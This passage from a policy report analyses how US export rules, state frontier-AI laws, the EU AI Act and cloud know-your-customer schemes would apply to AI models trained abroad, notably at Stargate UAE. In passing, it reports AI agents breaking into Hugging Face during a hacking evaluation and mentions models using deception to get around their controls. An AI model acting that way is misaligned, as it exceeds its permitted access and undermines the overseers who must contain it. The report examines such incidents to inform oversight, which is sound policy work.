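BIS may not have that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A company that lost a large customer because of the new rule would have good reason to challenge BIS's authority in court.

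### Whether the Gulf is typical

The Gulf projects are unusually large. The 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues surveyed have an average reported investment of under $500 million, though many published no figure. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would cost about a tenth of the total investment recorded in the survey, and the full 5-gigawatt campus would cost more than half of that total.

The US also controls chip sales to the Gulf more strictly than sales to most places. A developer that wanted to avoid American conditions would do better in South Korea or Europe than in Abu Dhabi, although it might then face stricter local laws.

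The US operator matters more in those countries because BIS issues no license there that could carry conditions. If a Korean company runs a data center in Korea for a Korean developer, the United States has no regular way to learn about a training run there. It could still threaten to restrict future chip sales, but threatening an ally over an unreported run would be a much larger diplomatic step than refusing a license in Saudi Arabia.

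Some host governments are starting to collect information about their data centers. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. With those figures, Malaysian officials could work out which sites are large enough for a frontier training run and ask only their operators what they are training.

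## How California, New York, Illinois and EU law apply to a model trained abroad

An official who knows which data centers are large enough for a frontier training run still needs a law that obliges the developer to answer questions. The United States has no such federal law, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models. The state laws apply to OpenAI almost wherever it trains, but they would rarely reach an Emirati developer that stays out of the American market. The EU can act against either developer only if its model is offered in the EU.

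### Two models and four laws

Suppose OpenAI trains a model with 3x10^26 FLOP entirely in Abu Dhabi, directs the work from San Francisco and plans to sell the model worldwide. Under the same assumptions as before, the run would take about 40 days on the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE.

Now suppose an Emirati company trains a model of the same size in the same place. It uses its own staff, keeps the model for internal use and offers it in neither the United States nor the EU. Its corporate group has annual revenue above $500 million.

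The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it in full. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines, in a bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). Illinois' SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and its text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

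| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has duties | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model; most duties start above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Anyone who places a model on the EU market |
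| Threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same | More than 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Does the place of training matter? | No clause on it | Yes, but deployment or operation in New York is enough | Only for the disclosure statement | No |
| Before training | Public safety framework | Framework and disclosure statement | Disclosure statement; framework from 2028 | Notice to the Commission, though its timing is open to dispute |
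| During training and internal use | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risks every three months | Incident reports within 72 hours; same summaries | Same as New York | Risk and security duties, open to dispute before a sale |
| At release | Transparency report with a summary of risk assessments | Same | Same | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data |
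| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| OpenAI's model | Applies | Applies on release in New York, perhaps earlier | Applies | Applies if OpenAI sells it in the EU |
| The Emirati model | Applies on a literal reading, probably not in court | Does not apply | Applies on a literal reading, probably not in court | Does not apply |

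The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, which predates the final act. All three states require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Lawyers' summaries of where the laws apply differ from the texts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes RAISE as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The act also covers models developed or operated partly in the state. OpenAI might therefore have duties under the act before release if some of the researchers behind the Abu Dhabi training run worked in New York.

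The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary writes that Illinois's SB 315 applies when a developer develops, deploys or operates a model at least partly in Illinois. That wording appears in the section on disclosure statements, but the sections on frameworks, audits and incidents contain no such limit. A court might still apply the limit to those sections.

### What a developer must do before and during training

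None of the state laws requires a developer to announce a training run, which is a large omission if the aim is to oversee training itself. Belfield's list of the duties he expected regulators to impose begins with notifying the government before a frontier training run. He suggested that this could develop into a mandatory risk assessment, and eventually into approval before training starts.

The states rely instead on a safety framework that each large developer must write and publish. It must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, responds to incidents and protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". In Abu Dhabi, the external parties would include G42 and Khazna. If OpenAI promised in its framework to apply certain protections at every site that holds its weights, failing to apply them in Abu Dhabi would violate California law.

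But OpenAI writes the framework, so it could adopt looser rules for foreign sites if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

Incident reports should give the states faster information, but the definition of an incident is narrow. If thieves copied the weights in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to report the theft only if it led to death, bodily injury or some other catastrophic harm. OpenAI would have to report a model that used deception to get around its controls, even if no one was injured, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

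The early part of a run may also fall outside the reporting duty. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, but a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By the tenth day, the Abu Dhabi run would have used about 7.6x10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model to report on.

Under the state laws, a developer cannot avoid the compute threshold by splitting a model's training between countries, because the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If OpenAI used 8x10^25 FLOP in Abu Dhabi and another 3x10^25 in Texas, the model would pass the threshold even though neither site's compute would do so alone.

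The EU's rules come closer to requiring notice before training. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. OpenAI would know that its model was going to meet the threshold when it planned the run, and according to the Act's preamble, developers allocate their chips in advance.

However, the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI could argue that it owes no notice until then. The Commission could answer that the words "will be met" would have little purpose if every duty began with a sale. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including development.

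### Internal use before release

A developer can use a finished model for months before selling it, so a duty that begins at release would come too late to prevent incidents during that time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the break-in led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek containment rules in a pending federal bill.

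All three state laws cover internal use to some extent. Large developers must address it in their frameworks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. Either way, OpenAI could complete the 40-day run between two summaries.

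The laws do not require these summaries to state where the developer trained the model or keeps copies of it. New York could ask for this information without a new statute, because the New York State Senate's bill lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting requirements by regulation. This power is probably the easiest in the three laws to adapt to training abroad.

A model shared with the host government might no longer count as internal. The states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report if it let an Emirati ministry use the new model for daily work before the public release.

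The EU's position on internal use is less settled. The preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. It adds that models with systemic risk, which include those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could use that sentence to claim authority over OpenAI's internal use. But a preamble does not create duties by itself, and the binding articles apply only if a model reaches the European market.

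### Foreign subsidiaries

SB 53 would probably still apply to OpenAI if an Emirati subsidiary carried out the training. The law covers anyone who "initiated the training", and executives who ordered the run from San Francisco would have initiated it on the parent company's behalf. The subsidiary would also count as a large developer, since the law adds together the revenue of companies under common control.

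The result is less certain if the subsidiary is more independent. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but does not treat one affiliate's training as another's. If the subsidiary had its own researchers, chose its own projects and licensed the finished model to OpenAI, the parent could argue that it was only a distributor. Davis Wright Tremaine reads RAISE as excluding companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models. The argument would be convincing only if the developer gave up much of its control over its most valuable work, so it is more plausible for a joint venture with G42 than for a wholly owned subsidiary.

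The revenue rule can also affect Emirati companies, because an AI company with no sales would count as large if it belonged to a group with more than $500 million in revenue. But New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization. An Emirati government research institute might therefore fall outside both laws even if it trained a model in either state.

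The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require could reveal some foreign influence. A privately held developer must name anyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. If MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that backs OpenAI, held a stake of that size, both states would learn of it.

### How far a state's law can reach

OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so the state's courts can hear a case against it. SB 53 requires OpenAI to write a framework, publish reports and notify the state, all of which it can do in San Francisco. Although the reports concern machines in Abu Dhabi, SB 53 does not regulate how an Emirati data center operates.

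The US Constitution still limits state laws that burden trade with other states or foreign countries. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although most of the farms were elsewhere. The Court held that effects outside a state are not enough on their own to strike down its law. The ruling helps California regulate the Abu Dhabi model if OpenAI sells it in the state, but helps much less with a model that nobody sells there.

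Opponents could also argue that a state law interferes with US foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The law interfered with agreements that the president had made with European governments. A company could claim that requiring reports about Abu Dhabi interferes with the US-UAE technology partnership.

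That claim would be weaker than the insurers'. The 2003 case concerned a law about specific events in Europe, while SB 53 applies to a developer's risks in general. The partnership's public terms also include nothing about safety reports. A court might take the claim more seriously if the White House said California was obstructing the partnership.

The Emirati company has much stronger defenses. Read literally, SB 53 applies to any person who trains a frontier model, wherever the training happens. But California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended them to. A court also cannot hear a case unless the company has a sufficient connection to the state. A company with no office, staff or customers in California could probably have the case dismissed.

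An office of researchers in San Francisco might give a foreign developer a connection to California. Becoming a US company, as BIS wants G42 to do, might not be enough, because a company incorporated in Delaware that worked only in Abu Dhabi could still have no connection to the state.

The states have commercial influence as well as legal authority over developers that want American customers. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois. Few developers would give up such a large market to avoid publishing a safety framework. This commercial influence does not extend to the Emirati company in the example, which has already given up that market.

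### Why the EU depends on market placement

A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. OpenAI would do this by offering European customers access over the internet, even if the weights stayed in Abu Dhabi. Before the launch, OpenAI would need an authorised representative in the EU to keep its documents and deal with the Commission.

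OpenAI could postpone these duties by delaying the model's release in Europe. It might lose European revenue, but in the meantime it could train the model, use it internally and sell it to Americans. If it never released the model in Europe, the dispute over notice before training would probably never reach a court.

The Emirati company could still come under EU law without intending to. If it published the model's weights for anyone to download, it might also be supplying the model in Europe. The AI Act exempts some open models from documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk.

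The Act's rules for AI systems, the products built around models, can also apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use what its system produces. If the Emirati company used its model to rank job applicants for a German employer, for example, the rules on hiring systems could apply to that service. The separate duties for powerful models would still depend on whether the company had placed the model on the EU market.

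### What regulators could demand from Abu Dhabi

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines. It can request documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. For an evaluation, it can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it.

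A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules. At 3% of annual turnover, that fine would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

The Commission has no right under these rules to enter a data center, in Europe or elsewhere. Officials in Brussels can test a finished model by sending it questions, as easily in Abu Dhabi as in Ireland, but they would need to enter the data center to count the chips or check whether OpenAI had reported every training run. The Commission also could not order OpenAI to stop training.

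The American states have weaker powers than the EU. None of the three state laws lets an official test a model, enter a data center or halt a training run. California requires developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

A state attorney general could obtain more information by suing. American courts can order a company to produce documents it controls abroad. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove that power. Emirati secrecy rules would therefore not fully protect OpenAI. SB 53 lets developers remove material from published documents to comply with federal or state law, or to protect trade secrets or security, but it likewise has no exception for foreign law.

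The fines are small for a company that can afford a frontier run. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per operation for Grok 4, the Abu Dhabi run would cost about $290 million, and California's maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.3% of that. New York forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day. If RAISE applied throughout the 40-day run and OpenAI failed to file, it would owe $40,000 plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

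Illinois law comes closest to requiring an inspection. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from the California and New York laws. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. To check how OpenAI protects unreleased weights in Abu Dhabi, an auditor could reasonably ask for access logs and records of who can enter the building.

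But the right covers only materials, not premises. OpenAI could invite the auditor to Abu Dhabi, but G42 could refuse entry. The state receives a copy of the audit report, and OpenAI may remove sensitive details from that copy.

Employees are another source of information. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. California's SB 53 and Illinois' law both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois' channel as an advance on California. New York has no such provisions. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could use California's protections to report a problem in Abu Dhabi, but an engineer employed by an Emirati contractor probably could not.

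### The proposed federal FRONTIER Act

A federal law could avoid many of the states' constitutional problems. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, reached the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with Republican and Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would impose heavier duties on larger developers, including model cards, which describe a model and its limits, and risk-management frameworks (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The highest tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in qualifying spending (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

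The emergency order is the bill's most important power for training abroad. According to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

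No state regulator has a comparable power. If the Secretary ordered OpenAI to suspend the Abu Dhabi run, its staff could comply from San Francisco. Even the provisional order could last longer than the planned 40-day run, although OpenAI could resume if the Secretary did not issue a final order.

Whether an order could apply to training abroad would depend on the bill's wording. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". That phrase alone would probably not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce does not show that Congress intended a law to apply abroad. OpenAI's decisions in California might still count as domestic conduct. Congress could settle the matter by stating that the law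 covers training abroad, much as the CLOUD Act states that it covers data stored abroad.

Such a sentence would help less against the Emirati company. The Secretary could send it an order, but a company without staff or assets in the United States would have little reason to obey.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its original form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, when bills from the current Congress lapse and sponsors must reintroduce them.

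Trahan's changes would also preserve more state law. According to PolicyRisk, the original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues write that with the changes, federal law would override only weaker state rules. Illinois could then probably keep its audit requirement if federal law required less.

### Voluntary commitments and sites abroad

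Companies can also accept oversight that no law requires. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments apply to the company as a whole, so they could plausibly cover its work in Abu Dhabi, but the reported terms do not mention foreign sites, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

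Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could provide much closer supervision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). An evaluator in San Francisco with access to OpenAI's training records could follow the Abu Dhabi run without traveling. Neither company appears to have promised that evaluators may visit foreign data centers, and OpenAI would need its partners' cooperation to promise visits to Stargate UAE.

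Agreements with safety institutes depend even less on location. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary agreements that give the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test the Abu Dhabi model remotely once OpenAI provided access. The agreements concern models, so they give the institute no obvious way to inspect a data center or stop a training run.

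The Emirati company would need to make its own commitments. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, set some precedent by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits they set themselves. That promise covers training in Abu Dhabi, but no regulator checks whether companies keep to their limits.

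## Foreign customers of cloud providers: identity checks and reports on large training runs

A foreign developer that sells nothing in California or Europe may not have to tell any regulator about its models. But if it rents chips from a cloud company, that company knows who pays and how many chips the developer uses. A know-your-customer duty would require the cloud company to verify the customer's identity and, in some proposals, report large training runs.

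The US government has tried several times since 2021 to require these checks and reports. The only such requirement in force with a fixed threshold is the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access, which is meant to identify customers tied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. If a Singaporean company with no such ties rented 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, no published US rule would require anyone to report the rental.

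### Why renting chips was not an export

In January 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS confirmed this view in 2014. BIS also held that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download it.

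This distinction works poorly for AI training because a company that rents chips for three months keeps the trained model's weights after the rental ends.

In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention rented computing, so Chinese companies could apparently still rent in nearby countries the chips they could no longer buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

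*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the US think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its AI computing capacity by about 60%. If all of those chips could work together at 35% utilization, they would repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 25 days, but they are probably spread over many sites, so no single customer could use them that way.

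### How a know-your-customer duty works

The idea comes from banks, which must establish who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied it to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government set a compute threshold, update it over time, and require cloud companies to keep records and report high-risk customers who exceed it.

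Suppose a Singaporean developer wants to rent 20,000 GB300 chips for 80 days from a US cloud company with a data center in Brazil.

The provider first checks the developer's name, address and means of payment, then finds out who owns the developer. Without the second check, a company that the provider would refuse could set up a subsidiary and rent through it.

Next, the provider estimates the compute. With the same chip speed and 35% utilization as in the Stargate example, the sum is:

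20,000 x 2.5x10^15 x 0.35 x 80 days x 86,400 seconds = about 1.2x10^26 FLOP

The provider knows the number of chips and the length of the contract, but it may have to guess the utilization. At 25%, the training run would use 8.6x10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26, but at 45% it would use about 1.6x10^26. A workable rule would have to specify which utilization providers should assume.

The provider must also decide whether the customer is training a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers mostly already have the information they need to distinguish large-scale training from inference, and to estimate the compute used, without reading the customer's data. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them, while the load from inference rises and falls with user demand.

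If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider sends a report to the government. The run in Brazil would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 66. If the provider then had 15 days to report it, the report could arrive on day 81, after the training had finished. A useful reporting duty would therefore start when the customer signs the contract, because the provider can already make the estimate at that point.

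The last step is to refuse the customer or suspend its access. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off rented chips at any time. But a report does not give anyone the authority to stop a run, and most cloud companies would not want to decide which models are too dangerous, so the government would need a legal power to order the suspension. Even then, the customer could continue training elsewhere if it had saved a copy of the model's weights.

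Identity checks and reports by cloud providers don't work for a developer that owns and runs its data center. If G42 trained a model on its own machines, it would be both the provider doing the checks and the customer being checked.

### The attempts of 2021 to 2025

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies. This first American attempt was meant to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names and had nothing to do with AI training.

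Under Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, US cloud companies were also to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, with a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The same order required developers to report their own frontier training runs and safety test results.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the cloud provisions of both orders. Providers would have had to verify every foreign customer and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. They would have had 15 days to report a large training run. The report would have included the expected start and end dates, an estimate of the compute, and the customer's measures to protect the weights.

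The duties would have applied to US companies and, through them, to foreign firms that resold their services. For example, a Korean reseller of Amazon's cloud computing would have had to check its customers' identities, but a Korean company renting out chips in its own data center would not, even if the chips came from Nvidia.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from any US company that planned, within six months, to carry out a training run above 10^26 operations. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 40,000 GB300s, would also have had to report them.

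This would have given the government notice before training started, which the state laws don't provide. OpenAI would probably have had to report a planned run in Abu Dhabi, because the duty applied to the company wherever it trained, but an Emirati developer would not have had to report.

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The 2021 order apparently still stands, so the Commerce Department could revive the identity checks without new legislation, but it might not be able to revive the reports that way.

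Under the May 2025 policy on models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence, foreign cloud companies as well as chip suppliers might need a license. A cloud company will find it much harder to establish a customer's purpose than the customer's address or chip use, and the policy set no compute threshold at which anyone had to ask about purpose.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress meanwhile began work on a law that would bring cloud services under BIS's rules. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

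Under the bill, cloud companies would have to check customers only if the Commerce Department wrote rules requiring it. The department could write such rules where the Secretary determined that use of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed, but would not need their approval.

Most of the debate was about China. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill by saying, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." But Representative Michael Baumgartner's examples of dangerous uses included training models that help build weapons of mass destruction or evade human oversight, which are also AI safety concerns.

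The House text could also be used for safety, because it covers access by any "foreign person". If the Secretary decided that very large training runs posed a serious risk, the Commerce Department could plausibly require licenses for Singaporean or Emirati customers. The bill would also cover foreign providers, since it applies to items under US jurisdiction, including Nvidia chips in an Emirati company's data center.

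The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. According to IAPS, it covers only customers tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. That limit would rule out a general scheme for foreign training runs.

It also covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines and brings its own software. Many cloud companies also sell platform services, in which they manage the training software for the customer. A Chinese developer that could not rent the machines could train the same model on a managed platform, so IAPS sensibly recommends covering both.

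The House text seems to go further and cover finished software, including access to AI models. IAPS cites a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access, although it was unclear whether existing law covered people who used the models online without receiving the weights. IAPS sees the bill as a chance to settle that question, but warns that too broad a text would give the government sweeping power over ordinary software.

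The Act does not appear to be in the final defense bill, at least under its own name. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4 to attach: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The bill's final text was still not public, so this conclusion could change.

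Part of the idea may survive in the AI Overwatch Act. Lau and colleagues report that an updated version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. This would give the November rule firmer legal support as it applies to China, but would not create a reporting system for anyone else. The Remote Access Security Act itself will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027.

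### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule without waiting for Congress. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on November 15, 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, but companies must already comply.

The announcement attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

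The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iran, Iraq and Lebanon among the embargoed countries, which include no Gulf monarchy.

The rule's limit, equivalent to about 750 H100s, measures computing speed, so a provider can apply it on the first day without estimating how much compute the customer will eventually use. The limit is strict even compared with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a small order, according to WilmerHale.

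The provider has to look beyond its direct customer. Holland & Knight quote the rule's introduction, which covers customers that train models for a company from an embargoed country, take part in the training, or provide models to such a company. If the Singaporean developer in Brazil were training a model for a Chinese company, its provider would probably need a license despite the developer's own address.

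The exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the chips must not be used for anything else for that customer.

#### What suppliers and operators must do

The rule divides the checks between the company that supplies the chips and the one that runs the data center. The supplier must obtain records of the data center's customer checks, including those on whether anyone from an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. It must also warn the buyer that a later change of use could require a license.

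Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier "knows" of a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one. If a data center refuses to answer questions about its customers, the supplier cannot ship the chips and claim it did not know.

Data centers that already served restricted customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. After that, the Bureau of Industry and Security says, they "face future export restrictions". This sounds more like a threat to withhold new chips than an order to disconnect those customers.

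BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. It now reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as covering a data center where one restricted company uses more than half the computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. A company that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services would have a reasonable defense.

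#### Foreign-owned providers

An Emirati, Saudi or Korean company that runs a data center with covered chips must follow the rule, even if it did not import the chips. US-owned operators are not exempt. BIS avoids regulating the rental directly by treating a change to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chips within the host country. Whether a court would accept this approach is uncertain, but it makes the provider's nationality irrelevant, unlike the January 2024 proposal.

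BIS cannot easily inspect or fine a company with no American business, but it can threaten the company's supply of chips by putting it on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a license for US goods. On November 23, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

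Holland & Knight adds that the rule creates a separate license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for the approved entities. This keeps the July arrangement in place after the repeal of the worldwide requirement. G42 can therefore still receive chips without a license, unless they are for renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese developer.

Most of these measures aim at adversaries, and the 2024 proposals came closest to safety oversight:

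| Measure | Main aim | Whose training it covers | Binds a foreign-owned provider in the host country? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Stopping cyberattacks, with reports on large training runs | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Only as a reseller of US services | Apparently never final |
| September 2024 proposal | National defense and safety | US developers | No | Apparently never final |
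| May 2025 policy | Adversaries' weapons and military intelligence | Customers from China and certain other countries | Yes, if it uses US-controlled chips | Largely overtaken by the November rule for large customers |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text | Adversaries' access, but broad enough for safety | Any foreign person, if Commerce writes a rule | Yes, under such a rule | Passed the House |
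| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text | Adversaries' access | Customers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Yes, under such a rule | Not law |
| November 2026 rule | Adversaries' access | Customers tied to embargoed countries or Macau | Yes | In force |

The rule could still help a future safety scheme. Suppliers and data centers now have to keep records of who owns large customers, and these records may show that a customer is Singaporean, Emirati or Korean. But BIS does not routinely receive these records, and the rule does not require anyone to record what an unrestricted customer is training. BIS could make safety tests a condition of a license for a restricted customer, though nothing in the published rule suggests that it plans to.

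### Splitting a training run among providers

A threshold of total compute has an obvious weakness if each provider counts only its own share. Suppose the Singaporean developer expects to be reported at 10^26 FLOP. Instead of renting from one company for 80 days, it rents 20,000 GB300s from each of three companies for about 27 days:

1.2x10^26 / 3 = 4x10^25 FLOP per provider

Each provider sees a customer at 40% of the threshold and reports nothing, although the model as a whole is 20% above it. If the developer uses a different subsidiary for each contract, the providers' records will not even show the same customer name.

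The developer could train the model at all three sites at the same time if they had fast links or exchanged less data. It could also use them one after another. At the end of the first contract, it would save the model, copy it to the second provider and continue training.

A developer can easily move a partly trained model between sites. If the model has a trillion weights and the saved file uses 16 bytes per weight, including the extra numbers needed for training, the file is 16 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in under four hours. The developer would lose some time setting up its software at each site but would not need a new training method.

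This might not even be illegal. If the law counted each provider's contract separately, the developer would have followed it.

#### What would close the gap

The law could define a run by the model instead of the contract, as the state laws do for developers, and make customers declare the total compute they expect to use. A developer could then no longer lawfully avoid a report by splitting a run across contracts. It could still lie, but it would risk punishment for a false statement if a government could enforce the law against it.

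A regulator could also set a lower reporting threshold and add up the reports itself. At 10^25 FLOP per provider, all three companies would report the Singaporean customer, and the regulator would find a total of 1.2x10^26 FLOP. The developer would need to use at least twelve providers to avoid being reported. To match the reports, the regulator would need the ownership checks to show that the three subsidiaries belong to one group.

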